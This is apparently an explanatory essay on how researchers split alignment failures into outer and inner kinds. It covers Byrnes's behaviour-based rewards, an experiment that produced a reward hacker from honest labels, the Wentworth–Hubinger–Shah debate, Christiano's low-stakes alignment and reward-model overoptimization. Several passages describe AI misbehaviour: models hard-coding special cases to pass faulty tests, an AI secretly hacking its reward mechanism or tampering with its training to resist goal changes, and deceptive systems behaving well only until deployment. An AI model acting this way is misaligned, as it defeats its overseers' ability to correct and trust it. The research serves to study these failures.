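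There are good reasons for the stricter standard. If an AI might be deceiving its evaluators, useful outputs are weak evidence that it has the right goal. Work on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) counts as outer alignment only under something like this standard. Examining a model's reasoning for signs of deception then becomes part of giving good feedback, although people have traditionally considered it inner alignment work. Other standards are possible, such as requiring evaluators of a formally defined task to notice every fault that someone could have demonstrated to a checker with limited computing time.

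The test also still depends on some counterfactual rewards, because it involves actions that the system didn't take. Suppose a lazy reviewer merges everything, but the AI happens to write only useful code during training. Every reward is deserved, and the record looks just like a careful reviewer's. To call the lazy reviewer's feedback bad, one has to ask what would have happened if the AI had submitted something useless. In a less obvious case, one would need to know whether the reviewers would have rewarded the AI if it had left out a requested feature because the feature would create a security hole.

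These questions are easier to answer than questions about human farms, because the situations are familiar and the reviewers are available to answer. But the lazy reviewer and the careful one produce identical systems, just as the two lava tables do.

Real feedback is also a mixture of correct and incorrect rewards. Programmers who review 10,000 pull requests will merge some bad ones. If they wrongly merged ten and the AI later goes badly wrong, the test has no threshold for deciding whether ten mistakes are enough to make the failure outer, an objection Shah raised. A simple count might not be the right measure, because one reward for switching off a safety check could do more damage than a hundred rewards for clumsy code.

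### A defence for rewards based on behaviour

Steven Byrnes thinks the distinction is useful for one kind of training. Byrnes's chapter *The technical alignment problem*, part of an introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, defines outer alignment as having a reward function whose output reflects how well the AI is following its designer's intentions. Inner alignment means that the AI finds an imagined plan attractive to the extent that carrying it out would earn reward. An AI can have either kind of alignment without the other because the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind plans using a learned estimate of value, like the one CoinRun's critic supplied, rather than the reward function itself.

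Byrnes's defence applies to what he calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend on what the AI does and not on what it is thinking. Suppose a programmer wants an AI that tries to do X, and ends up with one that tries to do something else. Byrnes describes two ways this could have happened:

- The AI did the wrong thing and got a reward anyway, or did the right thing and got a punishment. This is an outer failure.
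- The AI did the right thing for the wrong reasons and got a reward anyway, or did the wrong thing for the right reasons and got a punishment. This is an inner failure.

Separating outer from inner misalignment helps the programmer decide what to change. Suppose a reward function R rewards the AI exactly when it behaves as the programmer wants, but the AI still acquires the wrong motive. Byrnes expects that switching to another behaviour-based function, R′, would only make things worse, because R′ must sometimes reward unwanted behaviour or fail to reward wanted behaviour. The programmer would do better to keep R and change something else, such as the training environment.

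Both quiz scenarios are inner misalignment by this definition, because the AI never got rewarded in training for acting against the programmers' intentions. This is the feedback test with "good" defined by outward behaviour. Byrnes defines it that way because a reward that takes no account of the AI's thoughts can't reward good reasons, so the most one can ask is that it reward good behaviour.

The defence doesn't apply far beyond this setting, and Byrnes doesn't expect it to. He thinks training on behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan. Once the reward can also depend on the AI's thoughts, rewarding the right action done from the wrong motive is a fault in the reward itself, and Byrnes agrees that "outer" and "inner" then stop being meaningful. *Reward Function Design* describes rewards that depend on thoughts as rare in textbook reinforcement learning, although curiosity rewards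 are one example. It also suggests that human drives connected with social life and morality work this way. Shah replied that the labels could still be meaningful in such training if good feedback meant rewarding the right action for the right reasons. But he doubted that they would classify failures well, because most failures would be a complicated mixture.

Byrnes points out that, by his definition, improving an AI's inner alignment can make it more dangerous. Suppose an AI considers secretly hacking into the part of itself that issues rewards. The plan would earn a lot of reward, so if the AI comes to value it more highly, its estimates become more accurate and its inner alignment improves. Byrnes therefore treats the distinction between outer and inner alignment as a starting point for thinking about alignment and doesn't expect the two to have separate, unrelated solutions.

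### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

A model is reward hacking when it earns approval, or tries to, in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tried to produce a reward hacker without rewarding any hacks. People often assume that a model that hacks in use must have been rewarded for similar tricks in training. The experiment is a good test of the feedback proposal because the feedback was closely controlled.

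They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a set of short programming problems. Each problem came with tests the model could see, one of which was wrong. For example, one test for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test, so to pass it the model has to add a special case for those numbers, which the researchers counted as a hack.

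The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers gave the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the task. It told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this instruction it hacked 28 percent of the time, according to a second language model that acted as judge.
2. They sampled ten answers at a time, selected answers that weren't hacks, and filtered out any hacks that remained. One of them also read through many of the answers and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
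3. They trained the model on these honest answers but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking. They call this re-contextualization.

They then tested the model on new problems from the same set, with and without the instruction. It hacked significantly more often than the original GPT-4o-mini. When they instead left the instruction in place during training, the model hacked less often than before.

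Among other OpenAI models, re-contextualized training on the same honest answers raised the hacking rate of GPT-4o but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started high. In every model, though, it led to more hacking than training with the instruction left in. The researchers also report that re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. One reader objected that this comparison is unfair because the ordinary training kept the instruction. A model trained that way may learn to hack when told to rather than in general.

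The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. In the final training set, the model mentions the tests in 50 percent of these passages, says it intends to pass them in 32 percent, and identifies one of them as wrong in 20 percent. In the problem about the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed the faulty test, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct function. Training on that example reinforced both the honest solution and the thought of working around the test. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, concluded that the training had often reinforced the right choice for the wrong reasons.

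This would also explain why the models differed. A model that seldom hacks may learn mainly to consider hacking, while one that hacks often already considers it and may learn mainly to decide against it. The researchers can't rule out that subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that may have no obvious connection to it, also contributed. They expect this to matter most when GPT-4o-mini learns from its own answers. They did not train a model on the solutions alone, which would have tested more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

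If only the finished code counts, the feedback was good in all 146 examples and the failure is inner. If reasons count, some of the feedback was bad, but how much is unclear. About 47 of the examples include a stated intention to pass the tests, which is what most programmers intend. In a random sample of ten, one of the researchers found two clearly suspicious passages, one borderline passage and seven that looked innocent. If that sample is typical, about 29 of the 146 examples rewarded suspicious reasoning. The proposal leaves undecided whether a fifth of the data is enough to make a failure outer.

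Byrnes's version is also hard to apply here, because whether the training rewarded only good behaviour depends on whether the model's reasoning text counts as behaviour. The model produced that text, so a judge could have read it and rejected the suspicious examples, but it was also the nearest thing the model had to visible thoughts.

The label is also less useful for choosing a fix. Calling the failure inner misalignment suggests training on more varied problems, but the model failed on the same kind of problem it had trained on. A more obvious fix would be to select for innocent reasoning as well as honest code, which means changing the feedback. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 percent in the other models.

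ariana_azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models were hacking at the time. The experiment does show that assuming a model cheats because it earned rewards for cheating can be wrong.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* emphasizes that its training and test problems came from exactly the same distribution, and distinguishes its result from goal misgeneralization for that reason. A reader replied in the comments that the experiment did include a distribution shift, because the researchers removed all the hacks from the training answers but didn't do so at test time. Whether there was a shift therefore depends on whether "distribution" covers the answers or only the problems.

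## Which distribution outer alignment is judged on

A reward is "right" if it favours good behaviour across some range of situations, which could be those in training, those the system meets in use, or both. Alignment researchers had been using the term "outer alignment" without agreeing on which range they meant. This became clear in 2020, when one of them, John Wentworth, argued in the forum post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that if training finds the best possible policy and that policy later fails because its situation has changed, the failure is always outer. Richard Ngo objected in the comments, and Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah each proposed a different definition.

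### Wentworth's proof

Wentworth starts from the policy that earns the most reward in training:

π\* = argmax E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … | π]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over the training distribution. Outer alignment holds if π\* is aligned with what the designers want. Now suppose that training produces a policy π that behaves badly in use. There are two possibilities:

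- π is optimal in training. Then a policy can earn the highest possible reward and still be misaligned, so outer alignment has failed.
- π is not optimal in training. Then the training algorithm has failed to find the best policy.

For outer alignment, Wentworth requires every system that does well in training to do well in deployment. If outer alignment holds, bad behaviour can therefore come only from imperfect optimization. If several policies tie for best in training, a single bad one is enough to break outer alignment. One reader gave an extreme example in which designers add a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. A policy could then behave perfectly when it saw a 0 and do anything at all when it saw a 1, so outer alignment would fail even if nothing else had changed.

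Wentworth's main example treats evolution as the training process and reproductive fitness as the reward. Birth control pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so a disposition to want them cost our ancestors nothing. It lowers fitness today. Wentworth calls this an outer failure, because fitness in the ancestral environment is a poor guide to fitness in the modern one. Masturbation, on the other hand, was always possible. Wentworth presumes that it wasted something and that evolution would have removed it by optimizing more fully, which makes it an inner failure. (A reader doubted the waste, since getting rid of old sperm cells might improve the chances of a healthy child later.)

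The proof also applies to systems without goals. A virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread poorly on the mainland, and Wentworth counts that as an outer failure too. His example of a true inner failure is the greedy gene, which exploits a flaw in the way evolution selects by biasing inheritance in its own favour, so it persists even if it makes the organism somewhat less fit.

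This definition has a clear advantage: the classification doesn't depend on the reward for unseen situations. The two lava robots share a policy that is optimal in lava-free training and bad in lava, so both failures count as outer misalignment, whatever the designers' tables contain.

### Ngo's objection

Ngo replied that this would make nearly every failure in deployment an outer one, because designers can't simulate every dangerous situation in advance and most plausible threats involve an AI gaining capabilities that it didn't have in training. Even bad behaviour seen in training could count as outer if it was too rare for training to remove. Wentworth answered that training and deployment don't have to be identical, as long as the training procedure can cope with the shifts that designers care about. He gave the example of causal structure learning, which tries to learn what causes what,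 and whose main appeal is that it can handle such shifts.

Ngo preferred to ask whether the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have rewarded the behaviour highly. If so, the failure is outer. If not, it is inner when a mesa-optimizer chose the behaviour to further its own goals, and otherwise it is only a failure of robustness. Wentworth responded that if the reward function didn't reward the behaviour highly, training must have failed to optimize. But that doesn't follow when the behaviour never came up in training. For example, designer B's table punishes crossing lava, but B's robot still had an optimal policy for its training levels, which contained no lava.

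Another reader thought Wentworth's standard was impossibly strict, because hardly any objective makes every optimal policy aligned. That reader would call a failure inner if some optimal policy is aligned but training led to a different one, and outer if training generally couldn't have produced an aligned policy. In the example of mazes where every training door is red, the reader classed a reward for reaching red things as an outer failure. But heading for the door also earns full reward in all of those mazes, so an aligned policy was available and the failure is inner by this definition, unless mazes with blue doors also count. The classification therefore still depends on the choice of distribution, even when only one optimal policy has to be aligned.

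Ngo suspected that Wentworth took outer alignment to mean choosing both an objective and an environment, while Ngo took it to mean choosing only an objective. Wentworth agreed that one could separate the two choices. Outer alignment would then mean that the reward function favours good policies on the deployment distribution, and "robustness" would mean that policies that do well in training also do well in deployment.

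### Hubinger and Shah

Hubinger also judges the objective alone. He calls a reward function outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. The unlimited data cover deployment as well as training, so the system never has to generalize. Deception is therefore always an inner failure, because a system that behaves well only until deployment has to misbehave on some input, and training on unlimited data would have included that input. One reader objected that a system could return the correct answer to every input while hacking the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied that one can define the output to include such things.

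Shah defines outer alignment as the reward function encouraging good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment, or robustness, as the learned policy behaving well on the deployment distribution. Under these definitions, only inner alignment matters in the end, and designers who achieved it some other way would not need outer alignment. Shah also offered a weaker version, in which the policy only has to avoid catastrophe in deployment. In that version, outer alignment implies that the agent is useful, and inner alignment implies that it is safe.

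The three definitions label the two lava robots in three different ways:

| Definition | Where it judges outer alignment | Robot A (+100 for lava) | Robot B (−100 for lava) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Policies optimal in training must also do well in deployment | Outer | Outer |
| Hubinger | The reward function, on training and deployment data together | Outer | Inner |
| Shah | The reward function, on the training distribution | Inner | Inner |

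("Inner" has its wide sense here, since nothing in the example says that the robots are mesa-optimizers.)

Shah acknowledged why Hubinger needs the wider range. Hubinger would call a system inner aligned if it behaves well according to its reward function, and robot A does, because its table gives +100 for lava. If Hubinger checked that table only on lava-free levels, a robot that drives into lava would count as both outer and inner aligned. Checking the table on lava catches the mistake. The drawback, in Shah's view, is that anyone who claims a reward function is outer aligned has to argue about every situation that could come up. Shah would rather make that part of inner alignment and keep outer alignment as a property that designers can check from behaviour.

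Ngo asked whether Hubinger's range covers every input the system could encounter. If it covers only the inputs the system does encounter, a system could score perfectly by memorizing a finite list of answers. Hubinger kept to the inputs it does encounter, because the larger set is harder to define and relies on a counterfactual. So whether designer A's table is outer aligned depends on where the robot goes. If the robot never encounters lava in its working life, the +100 does no harm and the table is outer aligned. Hubinger also granted that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, in which case outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

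*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* narrows the range further with a definition that requires only that outcomes would be good if the actual AI, with its real abilities and opportunities, maximized the reward. A reward for merged pull requests might meet this requirement for an AI that can only edit code and fail it for one that can threaten the programmers.

### The proportions still matter

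Wentworth also objected that having unlimited data doesn't determine how much of it comes from training and how much from deployment. The pool might be 98 percent training data or 25 percent, and the optimal policy can differ between the two.

Suppose an action earns +1 in cases of the kind found in training and −3 in cases of the kind found in deployment. Doing nothing earns 0. The two kinds of case look identical, so a policy has to treat them alike. If a share q of the pool comes from training, the action earns q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3 on average, which is positive only when q is above 75 percent:

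| Share of training data | Average reward for acting | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | +0.92 | Act |
| 75% | 0 | Either |
| 25% | −2 | Do nothing |

With the 98 percent pool, the optimal policy loses 3 on every deployment case. If the designers care about those cases, the same reward function is outer misaligned for this pool and outer aligned for the other. More data won't settle whether the reward function is outer aligned. If a pool contains n deployment cases and n² training cases, both numbers grow without limit as n grows, but the share of deployment cases, 1/(n + 1), shrinks towards zero.

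The proportions matter in this example because the two kinds of case look the same. A policy that could tell them apart would act in one kind and hold back in the other, whatever the mixture, as long as the pool contained both. The stamped 0s and 1s would therefore restore outer alignment here on Hubinger's definition, even though they prevent it on Wentworth's.

Hubinger said that in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that come with the correct answers, perfect performance means getting every example right, so it doesn't matter how often each one appears. Frequency does matter in reinforcement learning. There, Hubinger would ask for the optimal policy in the Markov decision process (the formal description of an environment's states, actions and rewards) that the system actually encounters, so the proportions of different cases are the real ones. If every case in deployment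 is of the −3 kind, the optimal policy is to do nothing.

Wentworth disputed the answer about supervised learning with the example of a system that learns to detect cancer from MRI scans. In a finite dataset, no two images are likely to be exactly alike, so the system can get every one right. With unlimited data, images would repeat, and the same image would sometimes come from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to tell. No system could then always be right. The best it could do is give the more frequent answer for each image, which depends on where the scans come from. If an image means cancer in 60 percent of cases at a specialist hospital and 10 percent at a screening clinic, the best answer is "cancer" at the hospital and "no cancer" at the clinic. If the image is equally common in both places, its cancer rate is 59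 percent in a pool with 98 percent hospital scans and 22.5 percent in a pool with 25 percent hospital scans.

Wentworth thought this matters for finite datasets too, because real systems treat many slightly different images as the same. Hubinger replied that a definition of outer alignment should remove generalization issues. Wentworth thought a definition that works only when such issues never arise doesn't separate them out. Under that definition, errors in deployment would count as outer misalignment whenever seeing every input once isn't enough to prevent them.

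### Where the exchange ended

Wentworth accepted that a definition could validly judge the reward function on deployment data, but he asked what it was useful for. He worried that calling everything else "inner alignment" would lead people to think that inner optimizers were the main problem. Ngo had a similar worry, because inner alignment in this general sense includes any failure of capability or robustness. Hubinger said that in hindsight he and his co-authors should have used a separate term, perhaps "mesa-alignment", for the strict sense.

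Wentworth then updated the post to say he now thought that Ngo and Hubinger counted generalization errors as inner failures rather than outer ones, more or less by definition. He conceded that this was a reasonable division, though he found the names misleading, and restated his argument in their terms as the claim that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together imply alignment. Hubinger agreed that his outer alignment excludes generalization error, but disagreed that he had separated inner alignment from mesa-optimizers. He also didn't think that outer and inner alignment cover every alignment problem.

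The proof was still valid, but it no longer showed that other people had mislabelled their failures, because it relied on averaging over the training distribution and Hubinger had meant a different average.

In 2021, some of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiment named two ways of dividing up the problem. Hubinger's objective-focused approach is to find a reward function that favours good behaviour in every situation the system will meet, then make the system's own objective match it. Shah's generalization-focused approach is to get good behaviour on the training distribution, then make sure the system behaves acceptably elsewhere. Wentworth's original definition fits neither approach, because it includes generalization in outer alignment.

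The objective-focused approach suits systems that represent their goals internally, because knowing those goals would help predict what the systems will do in new situations. It is harder to apply to a system known only by its behaviour, because behaviour in a limited set of situations fits many objectives, and anyone who knew the behaviour in every situation would already know whether the system was safe. The generalization-focused approach avoids this problem and involves judging the reward only where it can influence the policy, but it requires a definition of acceptable behaviour in other situations. Shah proposes that the system should be trying to do what people want, at least on inputs that are reasonably likely to occur.

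Systems that predict instead of acting raise the same difficulty about data. One participant in a discussion of *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* complained that a definition of optimal performance was useless if predictors could meet it only with data nobody can get, such as infinite data from the right distribution.

### What "in the training distribution" can mean

The term "training distribution" is ambiguous when used to judge outer alignment. It may mean all the situations the environment could produce, only those the policy visited, or only those the policy visited often enough to learn from.

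A hypothetical maze has ten junctions in a row, each with two exits. Only one sequence of exits leads to a switch that turns off a smoke alarm. Because of a coding mistake, using the switch earns more points than anything else in the maze. An agent that picks exits at random reaches the switch once in 1,024 attempts on average, so it has about a 9 percent chance of finding the switch in 100 attempts. In 10,000 attempts, it will probably find the switch around ten times and may well learn to go there.

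If the training distribution includes everything the maze can produce, the reward is wrong on it whether the agent makes 100 attempts or 10,000. If it includes only what the agent visited, the reward is probably correct on it after 100 attempts and wrong after 10,000, so whether the failure counts as outer misalignment depends on how much the agent explored. Exploration also changes as the agent learns. An agent that learns to take the exit leading away from the switch 99 percent of the time at every junction will reach the switch about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

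Wentworth's formula covers everything the maze can produce, because π\* is the best of all possible policies, including those that head straight for the switch. By that standard, the agent that never finds the switch leaves the smoke alarm on because it is poorly optimized.

Even if the agent visits the switch once during training, that may not be enough to change its behaviour, because the visit produces only one update, and thousands of updates from other parts of the maze may outweigh it. Ngo's point about behaviour that was too rare in training for the algorithm to remove applies here.

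Knowing the boundary of the training distribution isn't enough to predict where a system will fail, either. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, the agent trained with the coin always at the far end earned almost as much in test levels when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it had only been bumping into coins by accident. But an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level collected coins anywhere, even though coins in the middle were outside its training distribution in every sense. Under Wentworth's definition, that training setup would still count as an outer failure, because a policy that looked for coins only in the last fifth of the level would have done just as well in training.

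### When training never stops

All of these definitions assume that training ends before deployment begins. If a system keeps learning after it is deployed, the data it encounters there becomes training data. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent shows how this affects whether a failure counts as outer or inner misalignment.

Tree Gridworld is a game on a 10-by-10 grid with at most ten trees. The agent earns +1 for each tree it chops. When fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log 11, where n is the number of trees, with a minimum of one in a million. The chance is about 29 percent with nine trees, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none.

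At first the agent seldom chopped trees, so the grid usually held ten, and its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As the agent became more skilled, it caused the distribution shift itself. While recovering from stripping the grid, it learned not to chop when three or fewer trees were standing, and eventually when six or fewer were.

A grid without trees was possible from the first step, but the agent rarely reached one until it had learned to chop. Shah and colleagues count everything up to a chosen step as training data, so the label depends on which step is chosen. If the step comes just before the trees run out, fast chopping has done well on the training data but will soon do badly. The failure is then inner by Shah's definition and outer by Wentworth's. If the step comes well into the period without trees, the training data include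 a long run of near-zero reward. Fast chopping is no longer optimal on those data, so Wentworth would blame imperfect optimization for the same behaviour.

Shah later suggested ending the training data at the point where a system starts to carry out its plan. A failure after that point would then count as a failure of generalization even if every later input were identical to an earlier one and the feedback had been good throughout. Shah agreed that the name would be misleading in such a case but didn't expect one to arise.

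In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Ngo asks how easily new rewards can change a system's goals. He expects that AI systems capable enough to matter most will keep being updated during deployment. If their goals change easily, people can train away misbehaviour they notice, so a bad outcome is mainly due to the rewards they chose. Ngo calls this an online outer alignment failure. If the goals resist change, the rewards in deployment are not the main cause. Better rewards earlier in training might have prevented the problem, which would make it an outer failure in an older sense. Or the system might have had a strong tendency towards those goals that no rewards could easily overcome, which would make it an inner failure.

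Ngo finds it plausible that an advanced system would learn quickly from a few corrections. He also finds it plausible that the system would respond to a penalty by learning that people catch this sort of misbehaviour, and would still want to misbehave when they won't. He draws no sharp line between goals that take 10 updates to change and goals that take 100,000, but suggests that anyone who needs a line could base it on whether updates could change the goal before a catastrophe. A reader objected that an AI that didn't want its goals changed would probably tamper with its training so that the updates had no effect.

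The idea of comparing the speed of learning with the speed of harm comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A situation therefore counts as low-stakes only if AI systems cannot corrupt their training or seize resources quickly. Christiano argues that a good objective is then most of what one needs. The system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it, and the total harm stays small.

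He makes this more precise with three quantities. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause if the system is aligned from then on, and k is the delay, in decisions, before new data can affect the system. The aim is to lose no more than a constant times ρk√T compared with an aligned system, so the limit on the average loss per decision from adapting to new situations falls as T grows. Leaving out the constant, if ρ is 1 and k is 10, the loss is at most 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and at most 10,000 over a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision.

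Standard results give a bound of this form only for convex problems, in which a learning algorithm can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, though Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice. He also doesn't think that low stakes guarantee safety. If people can't understand what their AI systems are doing, things could go wrong in thousands of small steps, none of which looks alarming.

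Where the condition holds, the choice of distribution for judging the reward matters much less, because the training data are continually updated to reflect deployment. The condition fails for a robot that would be destroyed the first time it crossed lava, and in the version of Tree Gridworld where trees never grow back once all of them have been cut down.

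## Reward models with a training distribution of their own

Many language models get their rewards from a reward model, a network that developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It scores any answer, including kinds of answer that nobody ever judged. The policy produces some of those during training, so mistakes in their scores shape the policy. The lava entries in the designers' tables, by contrast, had no effect because training never reached any lava. Because the reward model is also trained, we can also ask whether its own mistakes are outer or inner misalignment.

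### Two training runs

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. Developers sample pairs of answers from a starting model, the base policy.
2. Judges mark the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. They usually assume that judges prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the score. An answer that scores one point higher than another then has a 73 percent chance of winning.
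4. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to produce answers with higher scores.

During step 4 the policy moves away from the base policy, and its answers become less like the ones the judges saw. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better among the judged pairs, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then keeps writing longer answers after length has stopped helping. Gao et al. had seen policies do this in other experiments.

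Suppose the judges were right about every pair. The policy's failure is outer by the score test, because it rambled and scored highly. As with the CoastRunners boat, it earned those scores during training, so the label doesn't rest on any imagined reward. The reward model's failure is one of generalization: it learned from correct comparisons and extended them wrongly to longer answers. (It isn't really goal misgeneralization, since a reward model only produces scores and doesn't pursue anything.)

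That verdict uses the reward model to do the scoring. The judges' preferences could fill that role instead, so the label depends on which training run one takes as the unit:

| Unit | Training signal | What goes wrong | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's training | The reward model's scores | The policy earns high scores for rambling | Outer |
| The reward model's training | Correct comparisons | The reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers | Generalization failure |
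| Both together | Correct comparisons | The policy competently produces answers the judges would reject | Inner |

The forum post *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* isolates the problem by assuming that developers have a perfect reward signal, which is too expensive to use all the time, and that the agent is trying to maximize the reward model's score. Even then, the reward model may give incorrect rewards in unfamiliar cases, and checking only the signal and the agent's goal would miss this.

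### How a small average error permits a large loss

Developers normally check a reward model on comparisons like those it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, explains that good predictions there do not guarantee good behaviour on the answers that an optimized policy produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put numbers on the gap. For a single prompt, let r\*(y) be the true reward for answer y, r̂(y) the reward model's score and π₀ the base policy. They use three quantities:

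- The error ε² is the average of (r̂(y) − r\*(y))² over answers drawn from π₀.
- The regret of a policy π̂ is J(π\*) − J(π̂), where J is average true reward and π\* is a good policy chosen for comparison.
- The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over answers drawn from π. It equals 1 for the base policy and grows as π concentrates on answers that the base policy rarely gives.

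By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on answers from a policy π is at most √(C(π) · ε²). The same reward model can therefore be accurate on one policy's answers but too inaccurate to be useful on another's.

Suppose the base policy has only three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of base policy's answers | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
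| Ordinary | 89.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Odd | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong only about the odd answer, so ε² = 0.0001 × 1² = 0.0001. Over the base policy's answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.997 with the true rewards. But a policy that maximizes the score always gives the odd answer, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 0.9 compared with a policy that always gives the good answer. The maximizing policy's coverage coefficient is 1/0.0001 = 10,000, so the limit on the reward model's average error over that policy's answers is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which equals the actual error.

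Milder optimization does better. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score:

| N | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Up to about 60 samples, drawing more mainly helps to find the good answer. Beyond that, it mainly helps to find the odd one.

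Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret with the same two parts. If rewards lie between 0 and R, ε² is at most 1, and N is at least a constant times C(π\*) · log(R/ε), the regret of best-of-N sampling is at most a constant times

R · C(π\*) · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. For some combinations of base policy, reward model and true reward, the regret provably grows roughly as √(N · ε²).

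A cleverer algorithm can reduce the damage but can't always avoid it. Huang and colleagues show this for any prompt, any base policy and any C between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient a policy can have. For every algorithm that chooses answers using the base policy and the reward model, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε² and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most C for which the regret is at least ¼√(C · ε²). With the base policy above, C = 10,000 and ε² = 0.0001, this lower bound is 0.25. An intuitive reason is that a rare answer can get the same high score whether it is a real discovery or the reward model's mistake. The result shows that bad cases exist for a given average error, but not how common they are.

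Thin data can easily cause such errors. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a case with four possible actions, where the data include only one comparison between the second action and the third. With a probability of at least 0.26, the result of that comparison makes the standard fit favour the wrong action. The expected loss stays above 0.1, while the error of a pessimistic method, which marks down actions with little data, shrinks to zero.

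### Measuring overoptimization

Pushing the score up too far eventually lowers the true reward, an effect Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. Measuring it with people would have required too many judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside 10 percent for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

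They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers. With d as the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimization.

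In ordinary training, a reward model can fail because its labels are wrong or because it learns the wrong thing from correct labels. The experiment ruled out the first cause, since the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the truth. The policy's failure was still outer by the score test, but the fault lay entirely in what the smaller model had learned. Gao and colleagues expect that unfamiliar answers explain most of the decline. They point out that real judges' choices may not match what people actually want, which adds another source of overoptimization that their experiment leaves out.

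A person can make the same mistake as a reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But cars trained to maximize it blocked the on-ramps, which let the motorway flow freely and left other drivers stuck indefinitely. Here a designer, rather than a trained reward model, extended the rule that higher speed means shorter commutes from ordinary driving to blocked ramps, and most people would simply call the reward wrong.

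Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a language-model experiment in which a gold reward model supplied the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Optimization without restraint lowered it to 9.16, while optimization with a penalty for answers that the base policy rarely gives raised it to 16.94. Such penalties work by keeping the policy to answers that the reward model scores accurately.

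More comparisons move the peak in true reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The policy should therefore move further only as log M grows. The 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

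They explain this by treating the answers' true rewards as random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log n), where σ is the spread of true rewards, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. For the smallest reward model, a plain log M curve fitted almost as well. Their theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs before learning anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover judgements collected as the policy changes.

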